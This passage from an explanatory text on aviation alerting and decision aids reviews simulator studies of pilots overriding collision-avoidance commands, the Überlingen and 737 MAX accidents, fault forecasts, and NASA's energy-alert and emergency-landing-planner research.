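A pilot may have a different solution in mind even when a warning is right and its instructions are clear. Pritchett and Hansman (1997) studied such disagreements in three simulator experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*. In the task they chose, two aircraft approach parallel runways side by side in cloud, and if one strays towards the other, they may collide within seconds.

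In the first experiment, 18 airline pilots each flew 36 approaches to runways 4,300 feet apart, and the neighbouring aircraft strayed towards them every time. On two-thirds of the approaches, a version of the standard collision-avoidance system displayed an alert and commanded a climb or descent. To conform, pilots had to begin within five seconds and climb or descend at least as firmly as the system assumed, and they failed to do so about 40 per cent of the time.

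Slow reactions explain only part of this. Of the responses that began within five seconds, 39 per cent still did not match the command. Pilots who did not follow the command were more likely to have turned, perhaps because they thought a turn made the climb or descent unnecessary.

Near misses were least common when pilots saw a command and followed it. Pilots who saw a command and did something else still kept a safer distance than pilots who had no alerts, which suggests that the alert helped by prompting them to act. But the pilots chose whether to follow the command, so differences between the encounters may account for some of the benefit of following it.

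The pilots strongly preferred traffic displays that also marked the other aircraft's approach path, but they overrode the system more often and had more near misses when using them. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that the extra information gave pilots more confidence in their own decisions. It also drew attention to the other aircraft's sideways position, which may have encouraged them to turn. A display can therefore make operators rely less on an aid without helping them judge it better.

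Pilots also override the system in service. In a 1993 survey that Pritchett and Hansman cite, pilots reported deliberately not following its commands in about a quarter of cases. Some had good reason, since a pilot who can see the other aircraft may know it is no threat.

The second experiment tested how people would solve the problem alone. Nineteen participants, eight of them pilots, watched traffic on an approach path 2,000 feet away and pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying. On average they pressed it when the aircraft was 1,346 feet to the side, and this distance was much the same in most encounters, however quickly the gap was closing.

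Distance alone is a poor guide to how much time is left to react. At 160 knots, an aircraft that turns 15 degrees towards its neighbour closes at about 70 feet a second and covers 1,350 feet in 19 seconds. If it turns 45 degrees, it closes at about 190 feet a second and covers the same distance in seven seconds. In the fastest encounters, 91 per cent of reactions came too late for any of the six available manoeuvres to prevent a near miss. Some displays also showed the other aircraft's heading and its projected path over the next 15 seconds, but participants still seemed to judge by distance.

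Participants chose to turn away, with or without a climb, 91 per cent of the time. A system that commands only climbs and descents will therefore often conflict with what people would have done, even when its command is safer.

### Showing the alert's own criterion

The third experiment tested whether people would follow an alert more closely if they could see what triggered it. Nine of the 12 participants had some flying experience, but none were airline pilots. They did not have to obey the alerts.

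Pritchett and Hansman compared two criteria for alerts. The simple one triggered an alert when the other aircraft came within 1,350 feet sideways, a threshold that matched people's unaided reactions in the second experiment. The other, which Carpenter and Kuchar had developed at MIT, used the other aircraft's speed, heading and bank. It triggered an alert when the risk of a collision reached 1 in 1,000 even if the pilot climbed and turned away. The traffic display could show either criterion as a boundary around the danger area. The MIT boundary changed shape every second as new data arrived.

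The table shows how many seconds remained before the projected collision when each criterion would have triggered an alert, and when participants reacted.

| | Slowly converging aircraft | Rapidly converging aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Simple criterion triggers | 22 | 9 |
| MIT criterion triggers | 17 | 12 |
| Reaction with no boundary shown | 21 | 8 |
| Reaction with simple boundary shown | 22 | 8.5 |
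| Reaction with MIT boundary shown | 20 | 9 |

The timing of participants' reactions moved towards whichever criterion they could see. When they could see the MIT boundary, they waited slightly longer if the other aircraft was converging slowly and reacted slightly sooner if it was converging fast. Both changes were in the right direction, but in the fast case, which was more dangerous, they reacted only about one second sooner, still three seconds later than the MIT criterion would have triggered.

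In some runs, participants also received automatic alerts, based either on the boundary they could see or on the other criterion. They seemed to follow the MIT alerts most closely when they could see the MIT boundary and least closely when they could see the simple one, but their reactions varied too much to be sure. With alerts based on the simple criterion, seeing either boundary brought participants' reactions significantly closer to the alert. Agreement between the display and the alert may therefore explain only part of the benefit, and any visible boundary might have helped people decide.

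Participants tended to think the MIT alerts came too early, even when they needed to act immediately. Showing them the criterion changed their behaviour a little but did not fully persuade them. The experiment had no trust questionnaire, so it can't show whether their general trust in the system changed.

Designers can avoid some disagreements by adopting the operator's preferred solution where it is safe. The MIT criterion assumes that the pilot will make a climbing turn away, the manoeuvre that participants in the second experiment chose most often. A pilot who receives the alert then only has to accept its timing.

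In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested how 16 air traffic controllers responded when a computer's advice matched their own solutions. Some suggestions were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and others were a colleague's different solutions. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. Matching advice to the operator can therefore increase acceptance without making the advice more accurate.

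### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict less than a minute before they would meet and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinated to give opposite commands, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed their system's command and descended too. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

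The controller's plan could have worked if the 757 had stayed level, and the systems' plan if both crews had followed it. To choose between them, the Tupolev's crew needed to know that the 757's crew were already carrying out their half of the systems' plan, not whether controllers or computers are usually more reliable. The controller didn't know this either, because his screen did not show the systems' commands. His second instruction was based on the same incomplete information as his first, though it may have sounded like confirmation.

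A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001. The German investigators of the Überlingen accident found that international guidance on using the system was incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots must now follow the system's command even if a controller contradicts it. This rule gives each crew a better reason to rely on the system, because they can expect the other crew to do the same. It also makes overriding a command more dangerous than it may appear to the crew doing so.

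### Several alerts and no diagnosis on the 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both, a sensor on the left side gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls when this angle becomes too large.

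The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the false reading set off:

- The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall.
- The captain's airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's, and alerts reported the disagreements.
- Once the flaps were up, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches, it could start again five seconds later.

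None of these showed the crew that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed, and they pointed to different procedures. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew faced the same fault and used three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. The captain noticed the stabilizer moving automatically and switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, and the crew landed safely. On the accident flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few.

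Identifying the right procedure was not always enough. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft remained out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim seems to have been back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB criticised how Boeing had predicted pilots' responses. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and follow the procedure they had memorised. It tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but left out the shaking control column and the alerts that instruments disagreed. The test pilots therefore faced a much clearer problem than the accident crews.

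Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how much protection the design needed. FAA guidance permitted the assumptions, but the pilots on all three flights responded differently. Pritchett and Hansman's results had pointed to a similar weakness two decades earlier, when pilots often departed from the response assumed in the design of a collision-avoidance system.

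The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that safety assessments of the MAX and other airliners consider every alert a fault might produce, and it asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots. It also wanted the FAA to set standards for diagnostic tools that would show crews which action matters most when several alerts appear, and then to require that the tools be installed.

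### US alerting requirements in 2026

US rules already required alerts to be intelligible when several appear together. In 2020, Congress also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner design on or after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise corrective actions and respond to failures.

Congress later limited this requirement to designs whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, as the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that the change allowed the FAA to approve the MAX 7 and MAX 10 without an overhaul of their "antiquated" alerting systems.

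Instead, the law requires every 737 MAX to have two additional features, or equivalents. One is a third source of angle-of-attack data, a "synthetic" value that a computer calculates from other measurements. The other is a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, so that a false alert doesn't have to continue for the rest of the flight.

The deadlines depend on when the FAA certified the MAX 10. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency announced the certification on 20 October 2026. Newly built MAX aircraft must have both additions from October 2027 to receive an airworthiness certificate, and aircraft already in service must have them by October 2029. The FAA had certified the smaller MAX 7 that August, after requiring changes to its flight-control software and alerting system (FAA, 2026).

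With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but may not be able to tell which reading is wrong. With a third source, it can reject the reading that differs from the other two. In *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), Boeing expects the new system to prevent erroneous warnings and reduce confusing cues. Pilots currently have to work through an extensive checklist after an angle-of-attack fault, and Boeing promises a much simpler one in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026).

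These changes deal with the fault behind the two accidents by preventing false alerts. The diagnostic tools that the NTSB recommended could also help crews whose alerts come from some other failure.

Pilots who shut off an alert can no longer take its silence to mean that the condition it warns about is absent. The alerting rule in FAA (2022) requires an unmistakable indication of any suppressed alert.

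### When sources share a fault

On the MAX flights, much of what the captain saw and felt was consistent. The shaking column suggested that the aircraft was close to stalling, the low airspeed reading fitted with this, and the nose was moving down, which is the normal response to a stall. But all these signs came from one faulty sensor, so a captain who trusted them because they agreed would have reached the wrong conclusion. The first officer's instruments gave different readings, which were more useful because they came from a different sensor.

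When two sources agree, the second adds evidence only to the extent that it could have failed separately from the first. In the earlier ALARMS example, one alert raised the probability of an altitude deviation from 1 to 15 per cent, and a second, independent alert raised it to 77 per cent. If both systems relied on the same sensor and always gave the same result, the second alert would leave the probability at 15 per cent.

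Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit. Suppose that each system still gives a false alert 5 per cent of the time when there is no deviation, but four-fifths of those false alerts come from a shared sensor and affect both systems. The chance that both give a false alert is then about 4 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if they were independent. If each system still has a separate 90 per cent chance of detecting a real deviation, the probability after two alerts is

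0.01 × 0.81 ÷ (0.01 × 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.04) ≈ 0.17

or 17 per cent, barely more than after one alert.

Operators can find it hard to recognise that two matching readings share a source. In October 1996, maintenance workers left tape over the ports that measured outside air pressure on Aeroperú flight 603, a Boeing 757. The crew received contradictory speed warnings and could not trust their altimeters, so they asked a controller for their altitude. The figure on his screen seemed to confirm their instruments, but it came from the aircraft's transmitter, which used the same blocked ports. The aircraft was much lower than the figure indicated, and it struck the Pacific, killing all 70 people on board.

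The Lion Air first officer also asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude, and later for its speed. The speed was potentially the better check, because radar can measure ground speed without using the aircraft's air sensors. But pilots must allow for wind before comparing ground speed with their airspeed.

People and machines can also agree because both rely on the same faulty reasoning. Participants in the second MIT experiment might have trusted an alert set at 1,350 feet because it would have closely matched their own judgement. But like that judgement, the alert would not have accounted for closing speed, so it would have left them too little time to escape the fastest-approaching aircraft.

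## Forecasts of how a fault will develop and what it will affect

An alert set at a fixed threshold gives the least warning when danger approaches fastest, as Pritchett and Hansman found with aircraft on parallel approaches. Faults on board pose the same problem. In May 1983, a three-engine Eastern Airlines jet was flying near Miami when its engines leaked oil because seals were missing. The crew shut one engine down after a low-oil alert. The oil in the other two then fell for 15 to 20 minutes before their alerts came on, too late to prevent serious damage. Trujillo (1994), in *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information on Ability of Transport Pilot*, argues that the crew might have saved those engines for the landing if they had noticed the problem earlier.

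A fault forecast is a prediction of how a fault will develop, or what it will affect, if nothing is done. It is easy to confuse with an early alarm, which reports a small change that has already happened, and with a predicted outcome, which concerns the result of a particular action. For a hydraulic leak, the three might look like this:

| Type of message | Example |
|---|---|
| Early alarm | Fluid quantity is below 80 per cent |
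| Fault forecast | Fluid quantity will reach the low limit in 20 minutes |
| Predicted outcome | If you switch off the pump, the remaining fluid will last until landing |

An early alarm can be useful without predicting anything. *Usability Evaluation of Indicators of Energy-Related Problems in Commercial Airline Flight Decks* (Evans, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of one with airline crews in a NASA simulator. The autothrottle, which normally holds the aircraft's speed, failed without warning. A voice called out "airspeed" when the aircraft was 10 knots off the speed the crew had selected. In cruise and holding patterns, the median loss of speed was 13 knots with the voice alert and 25 knots with an ordinary display. But crews with the voice alert also had extra speed symbols on their screens, and crews with only the symbols also lost a median of 13 knots. The voice seems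 mainly to have made the results more uniform.

The voice alert depends only on how far the speed has changed. It sounds after a 10-knot change whether the aircraft is losing a knot every second or every minute, although the crew has far less time in the first case. A forecast has to take the rate of change into account.

### Extrapolating to a limit

The simplest forecast assumes that a reading will keep changing at its present rate:

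time left = distance to the limit ÷ rate of change

Suppose the fluid in a leaking hydraulic system has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent in five minutes, and the low-quantity alert comes on at 40 per cent. At 2 percentage points a minute, the fluid should fall the remaining 40 points and trigger the alert in 20 minutes.

The weak part of this calculation is the rate, because it depends on a small difference between two readings. If the gauge is slightly inaccurate and the measured fall is wrong by only 2 points, the forecast changes considerably:

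| Measured fall in five minutes | Estimated rate | Forecast time left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 1.6 points a minute | 25 minutes |
| 10 points (correct) | 2 points a minute | 20 minutes |
| 12 points | 2.4 points a minute | About 17 minutes |

Underestimating the rate by 20 per cent adds five minutes to the forecast, while overestimating it by the same amount removes just over three. The larger error is also more dangerous, because it makes the crew think they have more time than they do.

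Watching the leak for longer would make the forecast more accurate. After ten minutes, the true fall is 20 points, and the same 2-point error produces a forecast of between 14 and 17 minutes when the correct answer is 15. But the crew has to wait five more minutes for that forecast. Even with a very precise gauge, the forecast will be wrong if the rate changes, for example because the split in the pipe widens.

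### Pilots' own extrapolations

Pilots make a rough version of this calculation whenever they watch a moving needle. Trujillo tested how well they do it by having 18 airline pilots watch a dial on a computer for five or ten seconds and then estimate when the needle would reach the alert range. One dial was ordinary, another marked where the needle had been five seconds earlier, and a third marked where it would be five seconds later.

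The needle always stopped 50 units from the alert range. If the forward marker was 5 units ahead of it, the needle was moving at 1 unit a second, so at a steady rate it would reach the alert range in 50 seconds. The marker was always correct, though the pilots did not know this.

Pilots preferred the dial with the forward marker, but their time estimates were no more accurate with it. They were wrong by about 20 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds with the ordinary dial and 21 with the one that showed the past. These errors are large, since the true times ranged from only 20 to 80 seconds. The errors depended more on how the needle moved, averaging 13 seconds when it moved steadily, 19 when it was slowing down, and 26 when it had sped up and then begun to slow.

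The marker probably did not help because it showed a prediction only five seconds ahead, so pilots still had to extrapolate the rest. A countdown to the alert would do that calculation for them. However, if the computer assumed a steady rate, the countdown would be wrong when the rate changed, just as a pilot's estimate would be, and it would still show an exact number.

### Countdowns in the cockpit

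Trujillo (1997), in *Pilot performance with predictive system status information*, tested complete forecasts on simulated flights. Pilots who had them opened checklists, descended, diverted and declared emergencies earlier than pilots without them. They also acted earlier when the forecast gave them more time. Trujillo (1998), in *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information*, examined how such forecasts affected pilots' workload. The two papers describe the same design and workload result, so they probably concern the same flights and should not count as independent evidence.

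In the workload study, twelve airline pilots each acted as a captain monitoring while another pilot flew. On flights from Washington to Paris, they faced a loss of cabin pressure, an overheating cargo hold, an overheating engine and an oil leak. Without intervention, the alert would come on after 1, 5 or 15 minutes, or not until 45 minutes after the expected landing. Each pilot had one of three displays. After each flight, they rated their workload on a questionnaire that combined mental demand, time pressure, frustration and three other factors.

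| Message before the alert | Example | Mean workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 28 |
| Direction of change | "CABIN ALT INC" | 43 |
| Countdown | "CABIN ALT 7MIN" | 40 |

Only the difference between no message and the direction message was statistically significant. Countdowns may still add work, because their mean was almost as high and each group had very few pilots.

Trujillo attributes most of the increase to the work of deciding what to do. Airlines have procedures for a cabin-altitude warning but had none for a forecast that one would come in seven minutes. The pilots knew something was wrong but had to work out the cause and choose a response themselves. They also rated their awareness of the aircraft's systems lower when they had forecasts, perhaps because they realised there was something they did not understand.

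Forecasts also changed what the pilots concentrated on, which they reported every five minutes. Without forecasts, they named the aircraft's position and surroundings 49 per cent of the time and the wider mission, such as fuel, weather and alternative airports, 22 per cent. With either kind of message, they named the mission about half the time. This seems a sensible shift for a captain who is not flying and may need to divert.

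The notice an operator needs depends on how long the response takes. Descending from 37,000 to 10,000 feet, which would prevent the cabin-altitude warning, took four and a half minutes. One minute's notice would therefore be too short, and five minutes' would be enough only if the pilot began almost immediately. Acting early also has drawbacks if the forecast is wrong. A pilot who believed a false forecast of a cargo fire might empty a fire bottle and divert over the Atlantic unnecessarily.

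The study can't show how pilots would respond to such mistakes, because every forecast in it was correct. Trujillo called for research on how accurate forecasts need to be, on how many false alarms pilots would accept, and on pilots who were not expecting a failure.

An operator can often check whether the fault behind an ordinary alarm is present, but a forecast of what would happen if she did nothing is also hard to check once she has acted. If a pilot descends because the countdown shows seven minutes, the warning never comes on, and she may not find out whether the descent prevented it or a faulty sensor had produced the forecast. Even long experience may therefore not teach her very well when to trust a forecast.

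### Is the forecast doing the work?

Later research again found that people respond to faults sooner when given forecasts. In *Predictive Information*, Trujillo, Bruneau and Press had six private pilots and six non-pilots keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching three simplified systems for faults. On some runs, a countdown appeared in an alert message or beside the affected gauge. Participants noticed faults after 33 seconds with a countdown and 64 seconds without one. They also began the corrective checklist about half a minute sooner with a countdown.

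The countdown's location made little difference. People remembered the time left better when the countdown was beside the gauge, but they diagnosed the problem slightly better when it was in the alert message, presumably because the message named the problem.

Participants rated the workload of assessing the systems about 43 per cent lower with forecasts, the opposite of the earlier result. One likely reason is that they had a checklist to follow once they had found the fault, so they did not have to invent a response. The questions also differed. The airline pilots rated each flight as a whole, whereas these participants compared the displays directly at the end, when a general liking for forecasts could have influenced their answers.

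Neither experiment fully separates the benefit of a prediction from the benefit of hearing about the fault sooner. A countdown appears well before the ordinary alert, so it also works as an early alarm. Trujillo and colleagues did not test an early message without a countdown, which might have helped just as much.

The airline experiment came closer to a fair comparison, because its direction message also appeared early but without a countdown. The countdown's workload rating was only 3 points lower than the direction message's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To show that the countdown helps, an experiment would have to find that it led to better decisions than the direction message, such as waiting when there was time to wait. As in the airline study, all the forecasts in the later experiment were accurate, so it provides no evidence about trust in inaccurate ones.

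### NASA's energy alerts

A forecast can also concern the path of the whole aircraft. Pilots speak of an aircraft's energy, meaning its combination of height and speed, because they can trade one for the other. An aircraft with too much energy near the runway may not be able to slow down in time, and one with too little may stall. Evans, Young and colleagues, in *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies*, describe a NASA system that warns of such problems in advance:

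1. A computer works out where the automatic flight systems will take the aircraft if the pilots change nothing.
2. It draws this path as a green line, covering the next five minutes, on the map and on a side view of the route.
3. If it expects an energy problem, it marks the place on the line with a blue-green circle.
4. A message on the alerting screen names the problem, such as being high and fast on approach. A triangle in front of the message shows that the problem is only predicted.

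Eleven airline crews tried this display and three other new ones in more than 220 simulated flights between November 2015 and January 2016. In some flights, air traffic control left the aircraft too high or changed its runway late. Evans and colleagues assessed the energy alerts by comparing 14 pairs of flights in which a crew faced the same situation with the alerts and without them.

With the alerts, pilots who were flying rated their workload higher and their situation awareness lower, while pilots who were monitoring reported the opposite. The difference between the two roles was not statistically significant, but it makes sense because the monitoring pilot's job is to look ahead, while the flying pilot has to deal with the predicted problem as well as fly the aircraft. Evans and colleagues suggest that the lack of established crew procedures contributed to the extra work, much as Trujillo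 had argued about countdowns.

NASA tested the energy alerts again in a study that finished in February 2019 (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*). After two rounds of simulations, Etherington, Uijt de Haag and colleagues concluded in *Simulation Study of Technology for Predicted Flight Deck Alerting of Energy* (2020) that predictions can add to pilots' confusion. They attributed this to uncertainty in the prediction's inputs and to how far ahead it extends.

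For example, a crew may plan to slow down during a descent by extending the speedbrakes, panels that increase drag, in two minutes. The computer's forecast does not account for this plan, so it shows the aircraft arriving too fast. The forecast is correct if the crew changes nothing, but it is useless to them, and they may treat it as a false alarm. Fewer planned changes would fall within a one-minute forecast, but the crew would have less time to correct a real mistake.

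Another display in the first round of tests had clearer results. When sensors failed, it showed a diagram of which flight data were still valid and which systems the failure affected. Across 16 pairs of flights, both pilots rated their workload markedly lower and their awareness higher than with ordinary displays. The diagram came with shorter checklists, which must account for some of the improvement. The diagram showed effects that were already present, so it did not depend on predicting what the crew would do next.

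### Stating the consequence of inaction

A countdown shows when a reading will reach its limit, but the operator must work out why that matters. Chemical plants and refineries partly address this through documentation. Under standards such as ISA-18.2, engineers review every proposed alarm in a process called rationalisation. They record its likely cause, what the operator should do, how long she has to do it, and what will happen if nobody responds. If there is no consequence worth preventing, or nothing the operator can do, the signal should not be an alarm.

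For a storage tank, for example, the consequence of inaction might be "the tank overflows and releases solvent". Engineers use the severity of this consequence and the time available to set the alarm's priority. They can also use them to decide where to place the threshold:

alarm level = dangerous level − (fastest rate of change × time needed to respond)

If the tank overflows at 100 per cent and can fill by at most 2 percentage points a minute, and an operator needs ten minutes to deal with it, the alarm should come on at 80 per cent or lower.

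Some plants let operators call up this record on a screen when the alarm sounds. It then serves as a fault forecast written in advance by engineers, who can debate and check it without time pressure, but it does not change with the situation. In the example, the tank might be filling by only 0.2 points a minute, leaving the operator 100 minutes instead of ten. A live countdown would show the difference but not whether the tank contained water or solvent, so the record and the countdown complement each other.

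An operator can also question the written consequence. If she knows an automatic valve will stop the flow before the tank overflows, she has a reason to treat the alarm as less urgent. But the written consequence could be out of date, or the engineers may have assumed the worst case for every alarm. Operators who repeatedly read about predicted disasters that never happen could come to discount the predictions, much as they discount false alarms.

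### Showing where an aircraft can still go

The consequences of an aircraft fault depend on the flight. A failed cockpit window heater hardly matters in clear, warm air but could be serious on a route through ice. Pilots usually have to combine such facts themselves from checklists, weather messages and airport documents. Reitsma designed displays to do this for them, based on his analysis of how equipment affects the space and paths open to an aircraft.

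| Display | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Map | The route, with areas and airports that the failure makes unsuitable |
| Side view | Terrain, hazards and the heights the aircraft can still reach |
| Time and distance graph | How soon the aircraft can reach each point, and any time limits |
| Task list | Checklist steps and "operational alerts" for parts of the route that now have a problem |
| Function list | Functions that the aircraft has lost or is close to losing |

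Suppose a hydraulic failure disables the yaw damper, which steadies the aircraft when its nose swings from side to side. Turbulence is now more of a threat, and the checklist includes an instruction to avoid it. The computer combines this instruction with a weather report of turbulence ahead. It colours the turbulent area amber on the map, marks the part of the route that crosses it and adds an operational alert to the task list.

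Each airport appears on the map as a small plan of its runways. The colour behind it shows whether the airport is suitable, and a bar along the runway shows the length the aircraft would need to stop. The bar is green if there is plenty of room, amber if less than 500 metres would remain, and red if the aircraft would run off the end. The computer allows for the weather and the failed equipment.

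The function list leaves out failures that make no practical difference. If five of ten components fail but the remaining ones still do the job, the pilot doesn't need a list of the five. The display marks a lost function with "NO" and a function that depends on a single remaining system with "ONLY". It can also show a problem that would arise only under certain conditions, such as a sensor becoming unreliable if the aircraft enters ice.

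Reitsma's displays do not recommend a route, because he wanted pilots to keep thinking through the options themselves. He also decided against drawing the aircraft's maximum range on the map. The aircraft could reach that boundary only with particular turns and speeds, so a crew who relied on the line and flew slightly differently might fall short.

### Better-informed decisions

Reitsma tested the displays with 32 airline pilots, each flying alone in a simulator. Every pilot handled four emergencies: a fire in the cargo hold, a leak of hot air from a duct, a hydraulic failure combined with a loss of anti-skid braking, and an electrical failure. They handled two with the new displays and two with a modernised Boeing 737 cockpit that had a central message screen and an electronic checklist.

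Pilots had to decide where to land and how. Reitsma did not mark any airport as the right answer, because a pilot can reasonably accept a risk or choose a safe airport by luck. He counted a decision as informed only if the pilot had shown awareness of every factor that mattered, either aloud or in a survey afterwards. After he had excluded 11 runs, mostly because of technical faults or checklist errors, the results were:

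| Emergency | Informed with standard displays | Informed with new displays |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo fire | 7 of 14 | 11 of 15 |
| Hot-air leak | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Hydraulic and anti-skid failure | 1 of 14 | 3 of 16 |
| Electrical failure | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 12 of 57 (21%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

The improvement was large and appeared in all four emergencies, but more than half the decisions made with the new displays were still not fully informed. The standard was strict, and a pilot who knew something but did not mention it would have counted as unaware.

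Much of the improvement came from showing the weather on a map. In the hot-air leak, the pilots lost the system that keeps ice off the wings, and a coded text message reported severe icing north of 46 degrees latitude within one named region of airspace. Many pilots with standard displays thought the icing affected everywhere north of that line, including an airport outside the region. Only 3 of the 14 pilots with standard displays interpreted the message correctly, compared with 12 of the 14 who saw the area on the new map.

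The display links the weather to the state of the aircraft, which is new, although Reitsma acknowledges that weather maps already existed. The experiment did not include a group with an ordinary weather map, so some of the benefit might have come from a much simpler display.

The new displays did not save effort. Compared with the other pilots, those using the displays rated their workload as similar in three emergencies and significantly higher in the electrical failure, which also took them about six minutes longer. In that failure, they completed an average of 12.4 checklists, compared with 7 for the others. They also spent longer on their decisions, perhaps because they were aware of more problems. A student with no flying experience who tried the simulator chose an airport almost instantly from the colours alone.

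### Trusting a colour without its reason

Some of the pilots came close to doing the same. In the cargo fire, the checklist called for landing at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest one had a fire service too small for a Boeing 737, and the new map coloured it amber. One pilot rejected it because of the colour without finding out why it was amber. In the hot-air leak, another pilot, who had missed the icing message, saw an amber area over the destination and wrongly took it to mean that the aircraft would burn too much fuel to get there.

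Both colours were correct, so neither pilot was harmed by trusting them. But a pilot who doesn't know why an airport is amber can't judge whether the reason still applies. If the aircraft's wing were on fire, landing at an airport with a small fire service might be worth the risk, and two pilots with standard displays chose that airport knowing about its fire service. A pilot who rejected it because of its colour would not have weighed that risk against the danger of staying in the air.

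A similar problem arose with landing distances. After the hydraulic and anti-skid failure, the pilots could use only part of the flaps and had weaker brakes. The printed tables covered each of these conditions separately but not both together. The new displays calculated the distance for both, and seven pilots accepted it without checking. Others did the calculation themselves and, lacking the right table, made very cautious estimates. Leaving out those who calculated by hand, pilots with the new displays finished about five minutes sooner than those with standard ones.

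Accepting the computer's figure was the efficient choice here, but only two pilots with the new displays understood that the destination's runway was reported to be slippery, compared with six of those with standard displays. The computer had already allowed for the slippery runway, so pilots could use its figure without learning about the runway's condition. They would then have been less likely to notice if the runway report had changed or the computer had received the wrong one.

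Solid colours can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Reports of turbulence are estimates, but the displays coloured a whole region up to an exact boundary. Several pilots said that such areas are often drawn conservatively and that an airport inside one might be rejected too soon. Reitsma suggests softening the edges to show the uncertainty. He also proposes labels that give the reason for each colour, and a landing calculation that the pilot confirms step by step.

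These changes would give pilots more to check, but they would also take time, and the experiment did not measure how well pilots would use them. None of its emergencies included a deliberately wrong colour or landing distance. The informed pilots may have been better able to catch such an error because they knew the reasons behind the display. Those who relied on colour alone would probably have followed it to the wrong airport.

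## Predicted results of recommended actions

Reitsma's displays marked unsuitable airports but left pilots to choose where to land. An aid can also recommend an airport and predict the outcome, such as how likely a landing there is to succeed.

A pilot who follows an aid's advice about where to land soon finds out whether the landing works, but one landing is weak evidence of whether the predicted probability was right. If the aid gives an 80 per cent chance of success and the crew have to abandon the approach, the estimate may still have been correct, and few pilots divert often enough to find out. Their trust therefore depends heavily on what the aid shows them beforehand.

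NASA researchers have studied this problem with an aid called the Emergency Landing Planner.

### How the planner ranks diversions

In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart, and debris cut the DC-10's hydraulic lines, leaving the crew without the use of any control surface. A flight instructor on board regained some control by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 of the 296 people survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, cite this accident as one that prompted research on software to steady damaged aircraft. Their planner addresses the next problem, where to land.

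The planner starts from the aircraft's position and the speeds, turns and rates of descent it can still manage. It searches for routes to the runways within range, treating mountains as barriers and storms as areas that an aircraft can cross at a higher risk. It then estimates the risk of each stage:

1. **En route.** The probability of keeping control over a distance of D nautical miles is pᴰ, where p is the probability of keeping control for one mile. Bad weather and further deterioration of the aircraft lower p, and each turn adds a little risk.
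2. **Approach.** The probability of success falls as visibility worsens and as the cloud base nears the decision altitude, where pilots must abandon the approach if they cannot see the runway.
3. **Runway.** An aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for each knot of speed over the ground at touchdown. Landing at 170 knots into a 10-knot headwind therefore takes about 6,400 feet, and a shorter runway or a strong crosswind lowers the probability of success.
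4. **Emergency services.** Poor fire and medical services increase the number of deaths expected if the landing goes badly.

For most of these stages, the calculation has the form

expected deaths = people at risk × (1 − probability of success)

If 200 people are on board and the probability of success is 95 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 10. The calculation for the approach also includes people on the ground. The planner puts the diversion with the lowest risk first, so it weighs expected losses instead of following a strict order of goals.

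The probabilities are rough. For example, to allow for further deterioration in a damaged aircraft, Meuleau and colleagues assumed a 99 per cent chance of keeping control for each mile. Over 100 miles, that alone would reduce the chance to 37 per cent, which is hard to believe as a literal prediction. They needed figures that would rank the options sensibly, and did not intend to show them to pilots.

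Designers also have to choose which risks to include. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) describes a newer planner that accounts for disruption to other air traffic as well as danger to people on the ground. Two planners could therefore recommend different airports from the same facts, and a pilot would need to know which risks each included to understand why.

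### Crews who preferred the longer runway

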